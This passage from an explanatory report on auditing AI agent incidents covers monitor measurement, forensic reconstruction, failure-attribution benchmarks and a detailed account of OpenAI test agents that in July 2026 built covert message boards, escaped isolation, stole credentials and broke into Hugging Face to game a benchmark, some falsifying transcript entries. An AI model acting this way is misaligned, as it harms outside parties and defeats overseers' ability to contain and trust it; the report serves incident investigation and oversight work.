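| Kept by the slower check | 16 |
| Delivered to the person on call | 15 |
| Judged to be real | 12 |
| Agent stopped before the deadline | 10 |

The company could truthfully report that its monitor detects 90% of harmful actions, although it stopped only half of them in time. The 90% is also a rough estimate, since detecting 18 of 20 events is consistent with a true rate between 70% and 97%. The events should resemble plausible failures in this workflow, including omissions such as an unanswered complaint, or the company will learn little about how the monitor handles real ones.

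Some tests can run permanently. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, and tripwires based on deception. The support company could use a decoy customer record as a tripwire. No task would need that record, so almost any read of it would be worth investigating, which avoids most of the base-rate problem.

The auditor should also measure the time from the action to the alert, from the alert to a person's response, and from the response to the stop. The slowest cases matter more than the average, especially at night and on weekends. In the AgentDojo replay, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, typically only one tool call earlier. In another 17.7%, it fired only at that call. A person could rarely respond in that time, so a monitor meant to prevent such harm must be able to hold the action.

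The auditor takes a sample of closed alerts and checks who closed each one, when, on what evidence and for what reason. Dozens of alerts closed in the same minute suggest that nobody read them. A reason such as "known agent" or "test workload" identifies the source of the activity but doesn't show that it was harmless. A second reviewer should judge part of the sample without seeing the original decisions. If the reviewer often disagrees with those decisions, the company may need clearer criteria or fewer alerts per person.

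## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

When a complaint or alert arrives, the workflow may still be doing damage, and some of the evidence may soon be lost. The order of steps matters because a hasty repair can destroy the records needed to explain the fault.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Stop further harm without destroying evidence. Staff suspend the agent's credentials or pause the container it runs in, so that it can't act but its files survive. The common mistake is to restart or delete the container, which may also delete the logs inside it. Restoring the database from a backup does similar damage if nobody has first copied its current state.

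2. Preserve the logs, memory, configuration and model version. Staff copy them and store a hash of each copy. Many people save the transcript and forget the rest. If the agent resumes work too soon, it may overwrite its own memory, and an automatic update may replace the version of the harness that failed.

3. Revoke the credentials. This makes the suspension permanent and extends it to every credential the agent could have found or created. It goes wrong when staff revoke only the one in the log and a copied token keeps working. They should note what each credential allowed before revoking it, since those details may vanish with it.

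4. Collect records from systems that the harness doesn't control, such as the database, the mail server and the model provider. Two logs can look independent when one is only a copy of the other, in which case their agreement proves nothing.

5. Align the clocks. The investigator finds an event that two systems both recorded, takes the difference between the two times, and checks it against a second event in case a clock drifts. Without this step, an email can appear to precede the query that supplied its contents.

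6. Build one timeline. Each entry keeps its source and its original time so that someone else can check the merge. The danger is in treating two similar entries as one event, or dropping an entry because it doesn't fit.

7. Tie each action to a credential, an agent run and a principal. If several agents share an account and nothing else identifies the run, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess.

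8. Trace inputs backwards from the harmful action to the sources of everything in the model's prompt. Investigators often stop too early, and so do models. In *DataTrace* (2026), a test of tracing data faults to their source, GPT-5 found the cause 88% of the time when it was one link away and 67% when it was three links away. When a weaker model was wrong, it typically stopped about one link short.

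9. Test rival explanations. The three kinds of factor from Ezell and colleagues can supply the hypotheses. The investigator writes down what the records should contain if each hypothesis is true, then applies the but-for test to those that survive. The step fails when the first explanation, often the agent's own, is the only one anybody tests.

10. State the gaps. The report lists missing logs, entries that match nothing, and the conclusions that depend on them. The usual error is to treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

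If the agent is still doing harm and nobody can pause it, staff should revoke its credentials at once and accept some loss of evidence.

### A case in which two logs disagree

Suppose customer C complains that an email from the support company contained customer D's address. The investigator merges three logs into this timeline:

| Corrected time | Log | Original time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Transcript | 10:00:05 | Operator sets task 9127: answer C's question about a late parcel |
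| 10:00:20 | Transcript | 10:00:20 | Agent searches orders by C's surname and gets one row, C's |
| 10:00:20 | Database | 09:57:20 | Agent's account searches orders and gets two rows |
| 10:00:45 | Transcript | 10:00:45 | Agent drafts an email |
| 10:01:30 | Transcript | 10:01:30 | Employee approves the email |
| 10:01:32 | Transcript | 10:01:32 | Mail tool sends the email |
| 10:01:32 | Mail server | 10:01:32 | Agent's account sends C a message that contains D's address |
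| 10:01:40 | Transcript | 10:01:40 | Agent adds a note to C's record |
| 10:01:40 | Database | 09:58:40 | Agent's account adds the same note |
| 10:03:21 | Database | 10:00:21 | Agent's account searches orders and gets one row |

We can use the note to work out the offset between the two logs' clocks. Its text is identical in both logs, but the database timestamp is three minutes earlier, and two other notes from that morning have the same gap. The mail server and harness clocks agree to the second.

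With the clocks aligned, the transcript's search at 10:00:20 matches the database search that returned two rows. The database's connection numbers support this match, because that search and the note came through the same connection, while the later search, at 10:00:21, came through another. An investigator who hadn't aligned the clocks would have matched the transcript's search with the one at 10:00:21. Both are recorded as returning one row, so the logs would have seemed consistent, and the investigator would have looked for D's address in the agent's memory.

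The transcript and the database log therefore differ on what the search returned. Someone may have edited the transcript, the database may have miscounted, or the harness may have stored less than it gave the model. The transcript's hash matches the one the company deposited that evening, which rules out a later edit but not an earlier one. The investigator then asks the model provider for its copy of the request that followed the search. That copy contains two rows, C's and D's, because the two customers share a surname.

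The investigator now knows what the model received. To find out why the transcript differs, they run a search for two invented customers with the same surname. The harness again passes both rows to the model but records only the first in the transcript, because of a setting meant to save space. The discrepancy is therefore not evidence of tampering.

The email repeats D's address exactly as it appears in the second row, so the model probably copied it from there. The records can't show why the model used the wrong row.

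### What a rerun can show

Giving the agent the same task again and getting a correct email would prove little. The model's output is partly random, the provider may have changed the model since the incident, and D may have moved house or the courier may have delivered the parcel.

Turning off a model's random sampling doesn't guarantee identical output. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that a provider's servers can round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together, and that some current models may not offer a setting to turn sampling off. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent a hosted model the same requests again with the same random seed. None of the four replies they could compare matched the original, whereas all 34 matched on a server they controlled.

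Restoring a saved copy of the environment can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model, while some tool calls failed at random. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of calls failed, and at 20 when 20% did. The copies did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Restoring that position as well removed every difference. Agreement among reruns is therefore no evidence that they match the original. Every run had the same final result, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the differences.

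Reruns are more informative when the investigator changes one factor and repeats both versions many times. In C's case, the search results didn't label the rows with customer numbers. Suppose the investigator uses a fake mail tool and reruns the drafting step 50 times with the original results and 50 times with labels added. D's address appears in 12 of the first 50 emails and 2 of the second 50. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so the missing labels make this mistake more likely, and adding them is worthwhile. But some emails leaked the address even with labels, so the investigator can't be sure that labels would have prevented the original leak.

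Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to alter what the agent has read while keeping everything else fixed. The investigator can correct an earlier error, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute harmless text of the same length, or insert an error that wasn't there. Changing the source can have a large effect. In an experiment they cite, models corrected the same wrong claim 23–93 percentage points more often when it was presented as text from a user, tool or memory than when it was presented as their own earlier thought.

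Shah's method is meant to identify the step that caused a failure. It keeps every step before a chosen one fixed, reruns the model from that step many times, and measures how often the harm recurs. Rerunning from an early step also redoes every later one, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore selects the latest step from which rerunning still clearly changes the result. In a demonstration where a planted instruction leads a support agent to issue a refund, this rule selects the decision to refund rather than the tool call that carried it out.

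When a failure requires two mistakes together, Shah averages each step's contribution over many combinations of fixed and redone steps. In a simulation where two of three steps jointly caused the failure, the method assigned those two contributions of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost none. Shah tested the method only on small simulations with known causes. It doesn't cover real tools with side effects, such as sending refunds, because an investigator can't repeat those actions 50 times.

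### Finding the faulty step automatically

Reading long transcripts takes so much time that investigators have begun to delegate it to models, as the evaluation group METR did after the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Several benchmarks measure how well models do this task.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The task is to find the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures by hand and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels before discussing them. The best initial accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for naming the step where the error occurred. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues,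 2025), the best model also did poorly, scoring 11% on 148 annotated traces.

Newer methods first work out how the steps depend on one another. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to link each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of top films at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings at step 16, and gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16, since the table was right and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

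Deng and colleagues also reran the three original Who&When methods with the same current models. The ranges cover three models:

| Method | Exact step, Who&When | Exact step, 300 runs from Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 14.7–17.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 22.3–27.2% | 66.0–71.7% |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 31.5–37.5% | 64.3–70.3% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 76.3–80.3% |

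DeFA finds the exact step in about half of the original failures and comes within three steps in about 70%. An investigator can use its answer to decide where to start reading.

The higher scores on Who&When Pro warrant some caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers planted one error in each successful run and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. This makes the correct answer more certain, but planted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that examined each step's reasoning separately, so it couldn't compare steps. It still found 95–100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one system, the visible reasoning stopped after the planted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31–99 points when the researchers added reasoning after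 the error. Untrained models lost at most nine points, so this cue probably explains little of DeFA's score. On another benchmark, though, a similar classifier found 65.7% of planted errors and only 20% of natural ones.

Long runs remain difficult. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 24% accuracy on coding runs that averaged 120 steps, the best result among the methods it compared. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reduce how much text the model reads by following handoffs between agents and the reuse of the same content. Their method beat the most accurate alternative in each test by about 2–3 percentage points and used 66–90% less text, including on runs that averaged 156 steps. They didn't compare it with DeFA.

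A model can give a convincing explanation of an incident and still misidentify the step where the error began. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76 out of 100 for backing its answers with evidence but 39 for locating the original error.

Models do much better at checking a specific claim. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system that checks claims against both the transcript and the final state of the data. In one example, an agent reported that it had updated a spending report, but the saved total for Amazon was $1,147, while the account data it had retrieved gave $1,832.48. The system detected 97% of planted failures and wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs. It also beat the TRAIL benchmark's own judge on all three of TRAIL's measures. Investigators may therefore learn more by asking a model whether two records agree than by asking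 it what caused the incident.

### Missing records

Sometimes the logs that would identify an agent no longer exist. For example, a company may have pasted an agent's text into a ticketing system that removed its author and time. Nian and colleagues report experiments with implicit execution tracing, which slightly alters each agent's word choices as it writes. The changes form a statistical pattern that depends on a secret key, so an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage.

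In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent and largely recovered the order in which the agents had contributed. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy fell to 21–24%, compared with 0–4% for the alternatives. Picking an agent at random would be right 17–25% of the time, so the method's accuracy without identifiers seems too low to support a finding against a particular agent. However, the alternatives' near-zero scores suggest that the measure requires more than picking the right agent.

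The company also has to set up the patterns before the incident, which requires control over how the model generates text. The method identifies only which agent wrote a passage. It could indicate that the drafting agent wrote the sentence with D's address, but not which database query supplied the address or who approved the email. Nian and colleagues say that the method can't check compliance or repair altered records.

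More often, the logs exist but may be incomplete. To estimate how much they leave out, the investigator can randomly sample effects visible outside the harness, such as emails on the mail server, and look for each one in the harness's records.

Suppose the investigator checks 100 emails and finds a record of every one. If a share *p* of all emails had no record, the chance of a sample with no misses would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

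*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a check of 100 emails finds none missing, the missing share is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with none missing, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of emails checked, so a limit of 1% requires checking about 300. One missing email in 100 raises the limit to about 4.7%, and the investigator should find out what happened to that email.

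Even with a limit of 3%, nearly 120 emails could be missing from the records if the agent sent 4,000. The calculation also assumes that the sample was selected at random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that finding no mismatches in 24 states would give an upper limit of 14%, on a slightly stricter convention, but that their design doesn't justify even this figure because they hadn't drawn the states at random. A sample of emails also doesn't cover database reads, which leave no visible effect, so the investigator has to check those separately against the database's log.

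### From a technical cause to a responsible party

In C's case, the technical finding is that a search by surname returned two customers' rows and the model used the wrong one. Shah and Kathrotia stress that such a finding doesn't allocate legal or organisational responsibility. Responsibility depends on who had a duty, what they knew and what they could have done. If the approval screen used the shortened transcript, the employee who approved the email had no way to tell that the address was D's. The person who chose the setting may not have known that approvals relied on it.

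Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that dividing up responsibility can be impossible under certain rules, even with perfect records. They set four requirements:

- A party bears responsibility only if its action affected the outcome.
- Its share can't exceed its ability to foresee the outcome.
- At least one party bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

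The proof concerns feedback loops that include people and AI agents. For example, an operator's instructions shape an agent's work, and the result shapes the operator's next instructions. In the proof, an agent's combined autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how far it forms beliefs independently of the supervisor. Let *Λ* be the lowest combined autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop.

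Under the paper's assumptions, some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. By the second requirement, each member's share is at most 1 − *Λ*, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*). They can reach 100% only if:

*Λ* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

For an operator and two agents, the threshold for combined autonomy is about 67%. If both agents score 0.9 on each measure, their combined autonomy is 81%. Each of the three can then bear at most 19% of the responsibility, which leaves 43% that the rules can't assign to anyone. Better audits don't change this as long as the agents keep the same autonomy. Below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga construct allocations that meet all four requirements.

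The result depends heavily on the second requirement. The paper defines foreseeability as the probability of the outcome, given a party's action and information. A clerk who knowingly took a 1% risk could then bear at most 1% of the responsibility for the harm, even if no AI was involved. Few courts or employers would accept that. The tests on 3,000 simulated groups confirm the mathematics, but they can't show that the four requirements are the right ones.

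A solution becomes possible again if the rules have to assign only half of the responsibility, because the threshold for three members then rises to 83%, just above the agents' 81%. Tibebu and Shemtaga also point out that courts can hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that can't be divided. A company can similarly name an owner who answers for the workflow's failures, whether or not that person could have foreseen them.

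## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Both companies have published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have read the agents' transcripts, so an auditor can check much more here than in the PocketOS or Amazon cases.

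The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

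According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran so that agents could install software packages without contacting the internet directly. The agents used it first as a message board and then as a route to the internet. There they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in.

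### Warnings and responses

| Date | Warning or event | Response | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes none | Data flow, monitoring |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Monitoring |
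| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials | Access |
| 7 July | OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory and fixed the known flaw | It resumed the evaluations | Data flow, perhaps separation of duties |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Access: no record identified the principal |
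| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later | Monitoring |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere | It contacted Hugging Face, and the companies made the link | Access |

On 27 June, the responders established that agents were communicating through Artifactory and using it to reach other systems. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance more than a week later. The tool had detected the problem and staff had largely explained it, but their explanation hadn't reached those leaders.

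Stopping the run that day would probably have exposed the administrator-level compromise sooner, because agents had gained that access on 26 June. But it might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July and its agents still got out after the restart.

Before the restart, OpenAI dealt with the flaw that the agents had exploited. It removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. But agents could still write to a cache that other agents could read. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the night after the restart, and had a new message board by that afternoon. The next day, an agent exploited a different flaw to get around OpenAI's network controls.

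On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, the agents used a flaw in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets to get credentials for its production systems. They ran their first command there at 16:07 UTC, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

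*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test. They also read some operational records about searches.

The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the break-in. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of its role in the break-in. The tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store and took full control of a machine that ran Artifactory.

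The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI passed the credentials on to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies had been in touch on 17 July but had not noticed that their incidents were connected.

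### What the evidence supports in each category

OpenAI deliberately gave many workloads the same Artifactory credential. In May, agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. In June, they exploited a flaw that turned the credential's limited access into administrator access. These events are well documented. By July, OpenAI had already removed the shared credential from new workloads, and the agents built another board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The shared credential was therefore probably not directly necessary for the break-in. It may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI trained the research model while the earlier board and internet route existed.

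The agents used credentials taken from Hugging Face's dataset servers to reach its cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and staff messaging. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code. It recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials.

OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct connections to the internet, but they could still reach it through Artifactory, the package service. A data-flow map that showed Artifactory only as a source of software would have omitted both this route and the route between agents. Artifactory's cache was also a weak point for provenance, because agents stored altered software there under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

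**Separation of duties.** Public accounts do not cover who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether anyone outside the team running the evaluations had to agree. OpenAI's new response plan specifies who can make such decisions, which suggests that this was unclear before, though the plan may only record a rule that OpenAI already followed.

There is better evidence that the agents' actions were not fully separate from the records of them. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all apparently small tests, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs visible to its graders or monitors.

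The record is strongest on monitoring, and it includes both kinds of gap. The reasoning monitors described earlier were missing, and nobody stopped the run after the alert of 27 June.

Hugging Face may have had a similar problem. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the company's detection system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't state this directly, but it says that the agents spread through internal systems over a weekend and that serious signals will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which fits the report. Each of the agents' first probes also fell below the threshold for escalation, according to the security training organisation SANS.

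### Three reconstructions

Three groups reconstructed the incident from different records:

| | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs from an outside sandbox, matched with its own platform logs | Message-board entries and agents' transcripts | System logs, evaluation runs and training runs |
| Amount | About 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters | 1.2 million entries and about 1,300 transcripts | Millions of runs, for the study of behaviour |
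| Period | 9–13 July | Mostly 7–13 July | 20 April–20 July for the main events |
| Main gap | Which company's agents they were, and how many | Activity before 7 July and after 13 July | No outside check of the whole account |

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, relies on some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face was fortunate to recover while stopping the intrusion. The logs came from a sandbox that a customer rented from the cloud provider Modal and that the agents had taken over as a base. Investigators matched the logged actions with records from Hugging Face's own servers. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, but an AI model helped to decipher most of it.

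The 17,600 actions are those that Hugging Face could recover, and it gives no estimate of how many are missing. Some agents also reached Hugging Face by routes that didn't pass through the sandbox, so the true total is probably higher. The logs were also noisy, and SANS describes responders working through agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malicious software. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on evidence that was public from the start, including more than 500 files that the agents left in open repositories.

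METR and Redwood had records from the agents' side. The 1.2 million board entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", because Hugging Face could see from its logs what happened on its systems but couldn't easily tell how many separate runs were behind it.

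The records agree where they overlap. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's daily counts:

| Day in July | Actions recovered | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 | 1,130 | 6% |

These add up to 17,613, the total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the incident. Traffic on the message board also peaked on 11 July. METR found that many agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, which helps explain the decline. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

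### How complete METR's records were

METR's first sets of transcripts came from searches for signs of the intrusion and contained about 285 runs. To test their coverage, the investigators drew a random sample of board messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they traced only three to a transcript they had, and a closer search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25%. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

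OpenAI later supplied a larger set, which it had selected with a simple search for any ExploitGym run that mentioned the board. METR repeated the test with 100 random messages from 7–13 July:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts lost entries when a container reset to an earlier state, and others ended too early. The estimates are reasonable, but a sample of 100 messages is too small to make them very precise. By the method for random samples described earlier, one complete miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 4.7% of messages coming from agents outside the set. Seven missing actions are consistent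 with the transcripts capturing as little as 87% of the activity.

The test also covers only agents that wrote to the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without writing to the board would appear in neither the sample nor the search results. METR found agents communicating elsewhere, but its scans suggest that these channels carried a small minority of the messages. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the forbidden communication through Artifactory.

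METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and the working copy of Artifactory that OpenAI set up that day contained none of the earlier messages. METR's findings therefore can't show how the June compromise developed.

### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. Without those timestamps, an investigator can't tell whether an agent discovered a flaw or copied it from the board.

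METR estimated when an agent's steps happened by using the times the agent happened to see, such as in the output of a command, and counting steps to fill in the times between. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140. Step 110 is a quarter of the way through, so the method puts it at 10:05. But if step 101 was a command that took 15 minutes, step 110 happened after 10:15.

To measure such errors, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy. METR warns that errors elsewhere could reach hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimated times among these were accurate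 to within a few minutes.

That is good enough to show hundreds of agents joining the attack over a morning, but it may not be enough to show which of two agents had an idea first. METR noticed that a few agents seemed to have falsified entries before the agent whose method spread did, and it lists timestamp errors as one possible explanation.

### AI analysts and the models that refused to help

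Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as routine diagnostics. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigation, although it found no specific sign of this.

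The investigators checked samples by hand, but had to rely on the analysts' judgement for much of the rest. Counts from simple text searches, such as the number of board entries, therefore deserve more confidence than classifications of the agents' goals. METR also thinks the inquiry would have been impossible in six days on site without AI help.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

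METR met the same obstacle with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave METR access without the filters. This depended on the goodwill of the company under investigation, which an auditor can't always count on. SANS argues that companies should have a tested model ready, because an exception process is not an adequate fallback. The tests should use realistic attack logs, since a model that handles ordinary logs well may still refuse to process attack logs.

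### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. But METR could read the agents' reasoning, and in its analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other runs. An AI analyst assigned these motives, and METR had no time to check them closely. The motives also overlap, since 89 of the 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or earlier runs.

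The difference affects which fix would work. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They held back these answers because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents were attacking another company largely to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. Moving the solutions off Hugging Face might not have kept the agents away.

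### Whether the controls or the models were at fault

OpenAI identifies failures of both security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). For security, it says that no single barrier should be trusted and that independent controls should back each other up. It says that impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew other agents in contributed to the alignment failures.

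The evidence for the first condition is strong. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason.

Impossible tasks explain why the agents searched, but not why they continued after recognising the limits. In the transcripts that METR sampled for this question, agents often wrote that their actions were unintended. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that told one.

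A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. So the agents could apply ethical limits, but they rarely applied them to the attack itself. In the framework for cognitive errors discussed earlier, this looks more like a failure of decision-making than of understanding. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, may have misunderstood what it was deleting.

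OpenAI's training records show that cheating and forbidden probing of the surroundings increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface did not allow it. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. The division between model and organisation is less clear because OpenAI unintentionally trained this behaviour and also ran the environment that failed to contain it.

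After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production harness and system prompt instead of the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another, so it is unclear which one was tested. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

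These results show that a model's surroundings can greatly change its behaviour. But the missing safeguards may not have been the only cause, because a prompt works by influencing the model's choices. The experiment changed the harness and the prompt together, so it can't separate their effects. A 100-fold reduction could still leave some risk at this scale. If it applied evenly, it would reduce 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

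OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That may be a fair description of the break-in, but it is less fair for the behaviour behind it. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and OpenAI researchers told METR that these models generally tended to create message boards. METR also notes similar reports about other companies' agents.

The SANS Internet Storm Center considers the attacker's speed and autonomy novel, but not its methods. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes a similar conclusion from Hugging Face, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". These views strengthen the case for repairing controls first, but they do little to explain why agents trying to pass a test attacked another company.

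The but-for test supports both parts of OpenAI's conclusion. These agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face if the package service had had no internet access. Even with that route open, there would have been no harm if the agents had stopped when they recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Hugging Face's own flaws were probably necessary too, since the exposed user credentials alone didn't give access to its production systems.

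Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Prosecutors would have difficulty showing intent, because no public account suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to leave the test, whereas Morris released his program deliberately. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July would matter more to a claim of carelessness, but the public accounts don't include the internal messages that would show what staff knew when they made those decisions.

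## Independent audits and legal duties to keep records

In customer C's case, the transcript left out a row of the search results because of a setting meant to save space. If the team that chose the setting had also been the only one to investigate the leak, it could have truthfully reported that the model used the wrong row and closed the case without mentioning its own decision.

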